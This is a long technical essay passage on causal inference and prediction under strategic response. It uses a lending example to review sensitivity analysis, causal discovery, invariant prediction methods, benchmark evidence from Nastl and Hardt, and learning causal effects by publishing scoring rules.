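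Researchers have to set the limits by judgement. They often assume that the missing cause is no stronger than the strongest recorded one. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) points out that, according to the literature, there is no inherent reason why recorded variables should be informative about unrecorded ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that there are many ways to define the relative importance of the two, each leading to a different check. A small experiment can help, but Fawkes (2025) proves in *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* that, without further assumptions, there are limits on how well small experiments can correct estimates from other data.

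### Behaviour that the data do not contain

The formula for the course also needs data on people with and without the course at each income. If no low-income applicant had taken the course, the 70% in the table would be missing, and adjustment could not supply it.

The standard remedy is to drop the people who have no counterparts. Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a job-training programme is the classic test of whether ordinary statistical methods, using comparison groups from national surveys, can reproduce the results of a randomised experiment. They mostly could not. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) shows how different the groups were. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before the training, while men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000.

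In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used a subsample with longer earnings histories, kept only comparable people from the surveys, and came close to the experimental result. Imbens and Xu confirm that various modern methods give similar estimates once the groups overlap. But they also ran placebo tests, which estimate the "effect" of the training on earnings from before it began. These tests generally found a nonzero effect, although the true effect is zero. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right, since they may all omit the same variable. A lender could run the same test by checking whether the course appears to improve repayments made before it started.

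Dropping people also changes the question, because the result then describes only the part of the population where both kinds of behaviour occur, as Young and Dillon note. This seriously limits a lender that expects people to respond, since a new reward may lead them to do what nobody like them did before. The lender can only extrapolate from a model for those people, and the extrapolation can be wrong. In the spam test by Horowitz and Rosenfeld, the effect of one feature reversed just beyond the range of the old data.

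### People who affect one another

So far, each applicant's repayment has depended only on that applicant's own choices. That would no longer hold if the course worked by helping people compete for a fixed number of well-paid jobs. If one applicant in a hundred takes the course, that person may well get a better job and repay more. If everybody takes it, the same number of people get the jobs, and average repayment may not change. Estimates made when few people took the course could not then be used to predict what happens when everybody does.

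The usual remedy is to compare whole groups, for example towns where many people took the course with towns where few did. This captures effects within a town, but it assumes that people in different towns don't compete. It also shrinks the sample. A lender with 100,000 applicants in 40 towns has only 40 cases to compare, and perhaps none in which nearly everyone took the course. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) lists interference of this kind among a dozen areas with open problems in causal inference.

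### Interventions with more than one meaning

"Taking the course" may refer to several different activities. Suppose 90% of past participants attended a weekly class that adds 5.5 points to repayment, and 10% clicked through an online version that adds 0.5, so the average effect was 5 points. Once the lender rewards the certificate, most new participants will choose the online version, and the effect on them will be close to 0.5 points. Income has the same problem, since a promotion, a second job and a month of overtime can all produce the same figure on a form.

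The lender can define the intervention more narrowly and record which version each person chose. This leaves fewer cases for each version, and it doesn't help with versions that appear only after the reward is introduced.

Some interventions have no agreed definition. In a blog post, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML …*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman discusses an example from Lily Hu. Using causal methods to decide whether an employer discriminated against a Black school pupil with a grade average of 3.7 requires estimating how the employer would have treated the pupil's white counterpart. Hu asks whether that counterpart is a white pupil with the same average, one with 3.9 (to allow for the gap in grades at that school), or one with 3.82 at another school. We can't settle this with statistics, because the answer depends on what people mean by race and which of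 its effects they consider fair.

### Tests against experiments

Nobody can test the back-door assumption directly, so the best evidence on how well adjustment works comes from comparing its estimates with the results of experiments. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), the largest such test, analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. In each, Facebook withheld a campaign from a random part of the campaign's audience, so the true effect was known within sampling error.

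The researchers then ignored the random control group. Among the people eligible for the ads, they compared those who saw an ad with those who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 features of each user. One method matched people with similar probabilities of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then combines them so that errors in either model affect the estimate less. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the ads raised the rate of each action among people who saw them.

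| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method's median was still about three to five times too high. Gordon and colleagues consider this "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Facebook chooses who sees an ad through auctions that depend partly on how likely each person is to act on it, and it doesn't keep the details of each auction. The 5,000 features are a poor substitute for those details. The published version of *Close Enough?* discloses that two of the three researchers worked part-time for Facebook to get access to the data, and that the third is a Meta employee.

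Advertising is a hard case because the platform deliberately selects people who are likely to buy. The bias may be smaller when applicants decide for themselves whether to take a budgeting course. Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming that a long enough list of features can replace the few that matter.

In a later test, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of devices while other users could turn it on themselves, and Young and Dillon compared the two groups' results. For a general measure of performance, adjustment with well-tuned models recovered the experimental effect, but badly tuned models did no better than the raw comparison. For the outcome the feature was meant to change, even the best estimate was a fall of 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment.

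Sensitivity analysis made the biased estimate look more robust than the accurate one. A missing cause would have had to explain only 1.3% of the remaining variation in treatment and outcome to erase the accurate estimate, but about 75% to erase the biased one. The accurate estimate was so small that even a slight error could cancel it, while the biased one was so large that a serious error still left most of it intact. A better warning sign was that the recorded variables hardly predicted the targeted outcome among people who had turned the feature on.

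In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023), Gordon and colleagues train a model on 2,226 past experiments to predict the effect of campaigns that nobody tested. Its inputs include measures that would be invalid to adjust for, such as purchases that follow a click. The model explains 88% of the variation in effects per dollar across campaigns, compared with 19% for the industry's usual click-based measure. The figure falls to 72% for advertisers absent from the training data, and by 21 points when the model has to predict across years. The method replaces the back-door assumption with the assumption that the relation between a campaign's features and its effect is stable, but anyone paid according to the prediction has a reason to disturb that relation.

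### Causal foundation models

Research in 2025 and 2026 has tried to automate the estimation itself. A causal foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, on artificial data. They generate a random structural causal model, draw a data set from it, simulate an intervention and train the network to predict the result from the data set alone. After many rounds, the network can estimate an effect from a new data set without further training.

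Stith and colleagues tested three of these models on data derived from the job-training study. CausalPFN came close to the best conventional method at estimating how effects vary between people, with an average rank of 1.75 against 1.40. It took 18 seconds, while the conventional method took half an hour to tune and train. The other two, Do-PFN and CausalFM, recovered only a small part of the average effect.

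The speed is a real gain, but the test could not show whether the models work when some causes are unrecorded. The benchmark generates its outcomes from recorded features alone, so adjusting for those features is enough. The same is true of CausalPFN's training data. The CausalPFN paper proves that the model's estimates converge to the truth as data grow if, and only if, the assumptions built into the training data identify the effect. The CausalFM paper proves that a model trained on data whose assumptions don't identify the effect can't recover it even from unlimited data.

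These models still depend on the same assumptions, but the assumptions now lie in the developer's choice of training data, where a user is less likely to notice them than in an analyst's report. That choice also affects the answers. Stith and colleagues cite work that found a bias in some existing models and suggested that it arises because their training data contain too little confounding. Do-PFN's training data include hidden common causes, and its estimates are meant to show more uncertainty when such causes may be present. Newer models calculate bounds, perform sensitivity analysis or accept partial knowledge of the graph, which makes these existing remedies quicker to apply. Someone still has to judge whether carefulness is missing from the lender's files.

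### When a wrong estimate is good enough

Hullman's post reports a talk by the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who argued that the promise of causal methods for problems like these is partly illusory. These methods need assumptions that nobody can justify in prediction problems with many variables and no experiment. In Hullman's summary, the remaining problem is often a hard one in social science. For the lender, it is finding out why people take budgeting courses and what else they do differently.

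Loftus objects to holding causal models to a higher standard than predictive ones. People who use a predictive model usually want to act on it, which means relying on causal assumptions they haven't stated. An explicit causal model contains more claims that an experiment could disprove, which Loftus considers an advantage. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though writing them down doesn't make them easier to check.

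Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, question whether decisions need accurate estimates, since a decision depends only on whether the effect is above some threshold. If the lender would pay for the course whenever it added at least 3 points, the raw gap of 20 leads to the right decision, although it is four times the true effect. With a threshold of 8 points, the same gap leads to the wrong decision. Biased data can even lead to better decisions than a small experiment if there is much more of it, because the experiment's estimate may fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

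They illustrate this with data from an advertising experiment on almost 14 million users. A causal model estimated how much the ad would change each user's probability of buying. An ordinary model, trained only on the 15% of users who had not been shown an ad, predicted who would buy without seeing one. Whatever share of users advertisers targeted, choosing those with the highest scores from the ordinary model would have gained them at least as many sales as choosing those with the highest scores from the causal model.

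That works if the people most likely to buy are also those the ad influences most. A lender choosing which features to reward can't assume a similar overlap. It could overestimate income's effect on repayment by half and still be right to reward income, but if it mistook the payment record's correlation with repayment for an effect, it would reward applicants for padding their records.

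## Searching for causal features, and how they perform in new populations

A lender that doesn't know the causal graph can try to learn it from data. How much it can learn depends on whether the data come from one population or several.

### Why one dataset cannot orient an arrow

The reversed lending model generated the same data as the original. In the simpler case of income and repayment alone, if all the noise is normally distributed, the averages, variances and covariance of the two variables determine their joint distribution. An arrow in either direction can produce the same values for these, so data from more applicants wouldn't reveal the direction. A hidden common cause with no arrow between income and repayment could also produce the same data.

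Other kinds of noise can reveal the direction. Suppose income and the noise in repayment are each either −1 or 1, with equal probability. Repayment, y, is then −2, 0 or 2, and the best linear guess of income from repayment is y/2. This guess is right when repayment is −2 or 2, and off by 1 when repayment is 0. A reversed model would need noise that is independent of repayment, so the lender can reject it. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) mentions methods that rely on non-normal noise, curved relations or equal noise variances. A lender may find it hard to justify the assumption each method makes about the form of the equations.

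### Searching with conditional independence

A third variable can help even when all the noise is normal. In the lending model, income and the payment record are correlated, but among people with the same repayment they are independent. The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, looks for such patterns. Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*, describe a version that works roughly as follows:

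1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either in the whole population or among cases that agree on some set of other variables. Try small sets first, and note which set worked.
3. Look for three variables A – B – C in which A and C have no link. If B was not in the set that made A and C independent, point both arrows into B.
4. Orient any other links whose direction now follows.

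With income, repayment and record, step 2 removes the link between income and record. Repayment was in the set that made them independent, so the two remaining links can't both point into repayment. Three graphs remain possible: income → repayment → record, the same chain reversed, and one in which repayment causes both of the others. The algorithm therefore leaves both links undirected.

Suppose the lender also records serious illness, which lowers repayment and is unrelated to income. Income and illness are independent in the whole population but not among people with the same repayment, because someone who earns a lot and repays little has probably been ill. Step 3 therefore points the arrows from income and illness into repayment. If the arrow between the record and repayment also pointed into repayment, income and the record would be independent in the whole population, and they aren't.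 Repayment must therefore cause the record, so adding illness is enough to determine the direction of every arrow in the graph.

This works only if the data have no independences beyond those the graph implies. If a higher income raised repayment by 1 but also led people to take on debts that lowered it by 1, the two effects would cancel, and the algorithm would remove the link between income and repayment. Hidden common causes can also make PC keep links it should remove and then draw wrong arrows, as Claassen and colleagues explain. An extension called FCI allows for hidden common causes. It marks them with double-headed arrows and leaves the end of a link open when the data don't determine it.

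*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that analysts can rarely use the data at hand to check the result of causal discovery. A lender can test a predictor on past customers held out of the fitting, but those customers' data fit all three undecided graphs equally well.

### Is the search intractable?

David Manheim, who classified Goodhart effects with Scott Garrabrant, goes further in the blog post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, claiming that inferring causal structure is NP-hard. Manheim also calls getting causality right an "intrinsically computationally hard and sample-inefficient problem" that building AI won't fix. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody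 has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. When a commenter asked in what sense causal discovery was NP-hard, Manheim pointed to one paper and acknowledged not being an expert on computational complexity.

Some searches for a causal network can be done quickly, while others are NP-hard. *Learning Factor Graphs in Polynomial Time & Sample Complexity* (2012) cites two results about finding the network of arrows that scores best on a dataset. A fast method exists if the network has to be a tree, but the problem is NP-hard if each variable may have up to two direct causes, or if the limit is higher. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012) shows that finding the smallest network that can represent a distribution is NP-hard even if any question about independence can be answered instantly and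 correctly.

Claassen and colleagues explain why that proof doesn't apply to causal discovery. The networks in the proof can contain only one-way arrows, so hidden variables force a choice between two sets of arrows. A causal graph can use a double-headed arrow instead, which removes the choice. For graphs of N variables with at most k links each, their method finds everything that can be learned from the independences using on the order of N^(2(k+2)) tests, even with hidden common causes. The number of tests is polynomial in N but not necessarily practical. With 20 variables and up to three links each, the formula gives about 10 trillion tests, compared with about 3 million for PC, which assumes no hidden common causes.

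A lender needs to find only the direct causes of repayment, which can be much easier than finding the full causal graph. If every feature dates from before the outcome, there are no hidden common causes, and no effects happen to cancel, one test per feature is enough. The test checks whether repayment still depends on the feature among people who have the same values for all the others. The payment record shows why hidden common causes matter. It dates from before the new loan, but it reflects the same habits that will determine whether the applicant repays.

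Without such background knowledge, the problem can be hard even for one outcome. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear predictors in two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero regression weights in both. This remains NP-hard even when the data identify the causal weights. Earlier work had shown that an exhaustive search can estimate these weights with about as much data as ordinary regression needs to estimate correlations. So, contrary to Manheim's claim, the search is not always sample-inefficient, but the methods that avoid this inefficiency may take too long to run. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, the errors of any fast method can shrink arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate.

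A suitable assumption about the outcome can make the search fast again. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the outcome depends on several conditions that must all hold, apart from some noise. For example, people might repay a loan if their income is above one level and their debts are below another. The method adds one condition at a time. It rejects a condition if the repayment rate among people who fail it differs between environments, and it stops once the rate among people who meet every condition added so far is the same in every environment. Under the paper's assumptions, this finds the causes in polynomial time.

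Manheim also argues that even randomised experiments reveal causal structure poorly unless they test every combination of factors. This is a problem if each combination can have its own effect, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. But to learn whether one feature has an effect on average, researchers only need to randomise that feature.

All the hardness results concern the worst case as the number of variables grows. A computer can test all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 features, but 50 features have more than 10^15 subsets. For a lender with a dozen features, computing time is a minor obstacle compared with the arrows in the causal graph whose direction can't be determined from one dataset.

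### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues get more information by comparing environments, such as regions or years. If nothing changes the equation for repayment, then its relation to the full set of its direct causes is the same everywhere. Their method, invariant causal prediction, searches for sets of features with this property:

1. For every set of features, including the empty set, test whether the outcome's relation to that set is the same in all environments.
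2. Report only the features that belong to every set that passes.

One version of the test fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same average and variance in each environment.

Suppose a lender has plenty of data from two regions. The basic lending model describes the first region, and the second may differ from it in the ways listed below.

| Difference in the second region | Sets that pass | Reported causes |
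|---|---|---|
| None | All four | None |
| Incomes are 1 higher | Income; income and record | Income |
| Records are padded by 1 | Empty set; income | None |
| Incomes are 1 higher and records are padded by 1 | Income | Income |
| Repayment is 1 lower at every income | None | None (an assumption has failed) |

In the second row, income and record pass together because (x + z)/2 is still the right formula when only incomes rise. The second step removes the record. A lender that skipped that step and kept the largest set that passed would have a predictor that applicants could game.

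If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the probability that the method reports any feature that isn't a cause is also at most 5%, however many sets the lender tests. This is because the set of direct causes is one of the sets tested. It fails its test at most 5% of the time, and whenever it passes, the reported features must all belong to it. The lender doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, but it must assume that the difference doesn't affect repayment directly and, in the basic version, that repayment shares no hidden causes with the features. The lender also can't define the environments by something that repayment affects, such as whether a borrower later needed debt counselling.

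Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with gene activity in yeast. One gene's activity varied more in experiments that switched off other genes than in ordinary data, so the empty set failed. But its relation to a second gene's activity did not differ significantly between the two kinds of data. For this target, the method would therefore report the second gene, or nothing if another set without that gene also passed.

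In practice it often reports nothing, or only some of the causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, show why a partial list can be a poor basis for prediction. In their example, an outcome has two causes and two effects:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
X₃ = Y + U₃
X₄ = Y + U₄

All noise terms, including those that produce X₁ and X₂, have variance 1. The training environments differ only in X₁, so the method returns only X₁. In the new population, separate causes raise X₁, X₂ and X₃ by t each.

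| Features used | Squared error in the new population |
|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 + t² |
| X₁ and X₂ (both causes) | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The predictor with all four features is best until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the one with X₁ alone at every t. X₁ is a cause, but a predictor that omits X₂ becomes inaccurate as soon as X₂ shifts. The best predictor after a large shift includes X₄, an effect whose equation didn't change.

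### Invariant risk minimisation

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019, partly to avoid testing every subset. Instead of selecting features, it learns a way of combining them. Let φ turn the features into a summary, let f turn the summary into a prediction, and let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The method solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(f ∘ φ)
such that, in every environment e, no other f would give a lower loss with the same φ

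The second line requires a summary whose relation to the outcome is stable enough that the same final step is best everywhere. Without this requirement, the problem would be ordinary fitting to the combined data.

In the lender example, let the summary be a score ax + bz. The score passes if multiplying it by a constant wouldn't reduce the error in any region. If the regions differ in how noisy their payment records are, the only useful score that passes is x, which is the causal predictor. But if the regions differ only in how widely incomes vary, both x and (x + z)/2 pass. The method then chooses (x + z)/2 because it has the smaller error, but this is the predictor that failed when applicants padded their records.

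In this example, each region adds just one equation for the weights, so when there are more features than regions, many other scores will usually pass too. In the example by Kostin and colleagues, IRM produces the same predictor as ordinary fitting on all four features.

Hidden common causes can make IRM fail more badly. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated environments that differ in the average of a hidden common cause. The outcome rises with the feature within each environment but falls with it across the combined data. Ordinary regression learned the falling relation, and IRM behaved similarly. Information about which environment each case came from helped recover the rising relation.

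### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, the method with an adjustable penalty mentioned earlier, lets the lender choose a point between the best fit to past data and protection against large shifts. If the environments are regions, it minimises

(error within regions) + γ × (error between regions)

The second part is the average square of each region's mean error. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary regression on the combined data. Larger values of γ more heavily penalise errors that differ between regions.

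Suppose records are 1 too high in one region and 1 too low in another region of the same size. The best weight on the record is then 1/(2 + γ), with the rest of the weight on income.

| γ | Weight on record | Weight on income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Setting γ = 4 gives the weight that minimised the worst-case error for shifts of up to 2. In general, γ protects against shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the data.

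The same adjustment can help with a hidden common cause. In the version with family wealth, suppose incomes are 1 higher in one region and 1 lower in the other, while wealth is the same in both. The weight on income is then 1 + 1/(2 + γ). As γ grows, this weight falls from 1.5, the ordinary slope within a region, towards the causal effect of 1.

Gu and colleagues propose another adjustable method, which penalises each feature according to how much including it could make predictions vary between environments. Their example shows why someone might want a compromise. Suppose that in one set of photographs 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels stand on sand, and that in another set both shares are 70%. An invariant classifier ignores the background because its relation to the animal differs between the sets, but the background would still help in any new set where both shares are above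 50%.

All three methods can use only the differences that appear in the data. If the two regions differ in income but nobody in either has padded their record, anchor regression gives the record a weight of 0.5 for every value of γ.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt ran the largest direct test of whether causal features predict better in new populations, using 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained predictors on some groups in each dataset and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, for example, the groups differed by race.

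The researchers sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the feature. The causal sets were often small. "Arguably causal" features included these, plus any that plausibly affected the outcome or might both affect it and be affected by it. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking counted as causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure counted as an effect of diabetes.

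| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The models included combinations of decision trees such as XGBoost, several neural networks, methods designed to withstand shifts, and five causal methods, among them IRM. For each method and set of features, Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings and chose the best using data from the training groups. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

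In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all features were the most accurate both inside and outside the training groups, within the margin of error. Those that used only the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the predictors that used only the causal features did little better than always guessing the more common outcome.

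Causal features also failed to reduce the loss of accuracy in new groups. In seven tasks, this loss was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features alone. Causal features had the smaller loss only for hospital mortality, where the predictor always predicted the more common outcome. Such a predictor can be stable without using any features, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that a predictor is useful.

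Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features also improved accuracy in new groups in all five tasks that had any such effects. Used alone, these effects were no better than a constant guess, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in new groups.

Nastl and Hardt could run IRM and the other causal methods on eight tasks, and these methods never did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks, PC in four of 14, and FCI in one of 14. Some of the causes they identified were doubtful. For example, PC classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although Nastl and Hardt consider it a result.

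The researchers also checked whether labelling mistakes could explain the results. They removed one causal feature at a time, added one feature at a time to the arguably causal set, and tested 500 random subsets for each task. Only one task, predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set of features. Accuracy in new groups rose when the predictor ignored which skill the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this result does not support relying on causal features either.

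Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the minimax result, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in data like these. They also offer a simple explanation for why predictors that use all features do well. If groups differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best predictor for one group is also the best for the others, whatever the causal relations are. They also see no good reason to expect causal relations to be universal. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California.

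### The dispute over unstable causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage. They found from Nastl and Hardt's plots that many of the features with the least stable relation to the outcome were labelled causal or arguably causal. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and income in a task about public health insurance. Many of the other features had a stable relation to the outcome, so it is unsurprising that they helped.

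Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden common causes. This defends the theory but makes it harder to use. Nastl and Hardt labeled their features more carefully than most lenders would and still chose features whose relations changed.

The reply includes a simulation in which causal features do better. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features the researchers treat as non-causal, and s is 1 in the training data. If s stays at 1, the predictor with all features wins. If s becomes −1, so that the relation with r reverses, the predictor with x alone wins.

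The relation doesn't have to reverse completely for this to happen. If x and r are unrelated and b · r has variance V, the extra error in the new population is (1 − s)²V for the predictor that uses all features and s²V for the causal predictor. These are equal at s = 0.5, so the causal predictor has the smaller error once the relation has lost more than half its strength.

But the simulation can't show that causes are more stable in practice, because the result depends on which relation is stable, and the researchers chose which one would change. If they had put s in front of ax instead, a predictor based on r alone would have performed best after the reversal.

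*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about benchmarks in general. It gives theoretical evidence that a benchmark can reveal the advantage of causal features when the non-causal correlations reverse in the new data or become noisy enough. In benchmarks with such a reversal, models that are more accurate on familiar data are not consistently more accurate on new data. Researchers can check for this pattern before using a benchmark to judge causal methods.

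### Later evidence

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden common causes explain why using all features works so well. When an unrecorded cause shifts between populations, a non-causal feature that reflects it can make up for some of the missing information, much as the payment record helped during a recession. They tested five methods on eight of the datasets. Among these methods, Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training group, and VREx penalises differences in error between training groups. The table shows average accuracy in new populations.

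| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The arguably causal features did slightly better than all features for three of the five methods. These figures are averages over five random settings, without the tuning Nastl and Hardt did, so they don't overturn the earlier result. Still, the advantage of using every feature appears small once the predictor has a broad set of plausible causes. The narrow causal set did worst with every method.

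Two papers report gains from looser uses of causal ideas. *CAFE* (2026) builds new features using an approximate causal graph as a guide. On US census data, its method kept 91–95% of its original performance when the state or year changed. In two of the three tests, a competing method based on correlations did worse on the new data than the raw features did. CAFE also lost much less accuracy than its competitors under artificial shifts, but the researchers designed those shifts to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which favours a causal method. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) selects features that give a low average error and similar errors across environments, and reports better predictions under shift than competing methods. Because it selects for stability, it doesn't require anyone to decide which features are causes.

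Kostin and colleagues study the case where the lender has a few known outcomes from the new population. The lender can fit several candidate predictors to the old data and use the new cases to choose between them. The number of new cases needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates, and they prove that no method can reliably manage with far fewer. In simulations of their four-feature example, they used four or eight new cases. The method did about as well as the predictor with all features after small shifts, and about as well as the best invariant predictor after large ones. It did worse after moderate shifts, especially with four cases. After large shifts, it succeeded even without any causal knowledge, when it had to choose among all 16 subsets of features, because the bad predictors were clearly wrong.

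### Differences between populations and responses to a rule

None of the 16 tasks compares people before and after they learned how a predictor would score them. The tasks compare groups that differ in other ways, such as where people live or which hospital treats them. Those differences don't depend on the predictor's weights, but applicants' responses do, because applicants concentrate on the features that raise their score most easily. A payment record that predicts repayment across 50 states could therefore stop predicting it within a year of the lender publishing its rule.

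The tests also contain few features like the payment record, the kind that worries lenders. According to Reddy and colleagues, the features cause the outcome in 11 of the 16 datasets, and in the other five, effects of the outcome are much rarer than causes.

Gaming can also create the conditions in which Salaudeen and colleagues expect causal features to perform better. When everyone with a record between −3 and 1 raised it to exactly 1, the record could no longer distinguish between them. Natural differences between populations may rarely weaken a correlation that much, but a published threshold can, because applicants know exactly how far to raise their records.

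The results still matter to a lender that expects gaming. Most features in these datasets are ones that few applicants could or would change to get a loan, and the lender would lose accuracy by dropping those that aren't causes. The labelling dispute also shows that expert judgement is an unreliable guide to which relations will last. For features that people can change easily, accuracy in another state is weak evidence of whether they will stay predictive, so the lender needs to see what happens once people have a reason to change them.

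## Learning causes from responses to a deployed rule

Each time a lender publishes a scoring rule, it gives people a reason to change their features. If the rule puts more weight on the payment record, applicants will try to improve their records, and once their loans fall due, the lender can check whether they also repay more.

### Publishing a rule as an experiment

The rule is itself a variable that the lender sets. Its weights influence people's features, and the features may influence repayment:

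weights → features → repayment

Suppose the lender randomly splits its applicants into two groups and gives one group a rule that puts more weight on the record. Before they see the rules, the groups have the same average wealth and carefulness, so any later difference in repayment comes from their responses. The lender can then learn whether padding the record changes repayment, which past data could not settle. Padding has no effect on repayment in the original lending model, but in the model with reversed arrows, each unit of padding raises repayment by two thirds of a unit.

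*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses this idea to get around the theorem of Miller and colleagues, which concerns a program that receives only a data distribution and a cost function. A lender can also try out rules.

If the lender randomly assigns a reward for taking the budgeting course, instead of the course itself, it also measures the course's effect on the people the reward attracts, which is the effect it needs to know. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020) makes a related point about A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of something on random groups. When people respond strategically to how an institution allocates treatments, the institution needs new kinds of experiments to learn whom to treat.

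### Three aims that can conflict

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three things an institution may want: a rule that leads to the best outcomes, a rule that predicts outcomes accurately after people respond to it, and the correct coefficients, meaning the effect of each feature on the outcome. They use the example of a car insurer to show that there may be no single rule that achieves all three.

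The insurer records whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but it can't observe how defensively they drive. In this invented example, a motorcycle licence and defensive driving each add one point to safety, and the other two features add nothing. But people who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it, and people who learn to ride a motorcycle become more reckless.

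| Feature | Its own effect on safety | Change in safety if the insurer rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Car ownership | 0 | +2 |
| Minivan | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | +1 | −1 |

Minivans help with prediction because cautious parents tend to drive them. Rewarding car ownership makes driving safer. The licence is the only one of the three features with an effect of its own, but rewarding it makes the roads more dangerous. By the paper's formula, the best rule for safety weights car ownership, minivans and the licence in the ratio 2 : 0 : −1, so it penalises the licence.

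The paper gives a separate algorithm for each aim. All of them assume that outcomes are linear in the features and that the cost of effort is quadratic.

To find the rule with the best outcomes, the insurer first publishes a rule that puts no weight on any feature and records the average outcome. Then, for each feature, it publishes a rule that puts weight only on that feature and records how much the average outcome changes. Weights proportional to these changes give the best rule of a given overall size. With d features, this takes d + 1 rules, which the insurer can try at the same time on separate groups. The insurer doesn't need to know the hidden features or what people can do to change the visible ones. The number of people needed per rule is proportional to d and inversely proportional to the shortfall from the best possible outcome that the insurer will accept.

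To find a rule that predicts accurately, Shavit and colleagues split the squared error into the error on the original population and the error in predicting how people's responses change the outcome. In the lending model, these are the two terms of 0.5 + m²/4, the error of (x + z)/2 after everyone pads by m. The sum is hard to minimise in general because a search can stop at a rule that is only locally best. They give an efficient method for cases where the rule fitted to past data overestimates the effect of responses, as a rule that rewards padding does.

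The algorithm can recover the coefficients here only if the institution records every feature that affects the outcome. It publishes rules that push people's features in directions that used to vary little, then runs an ordinary regression on the more varied data.

Shavit and colleagues write that with every feature visible, the causal weights satisfy all three aims. But by their formula, these weights don't generally produce the best outcomes. If two features have the same effect on the outcome, but people change one of them four times as much per unit of weight, the best rule for outcomes gives that feature four times the weight.

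### Learning by retraining

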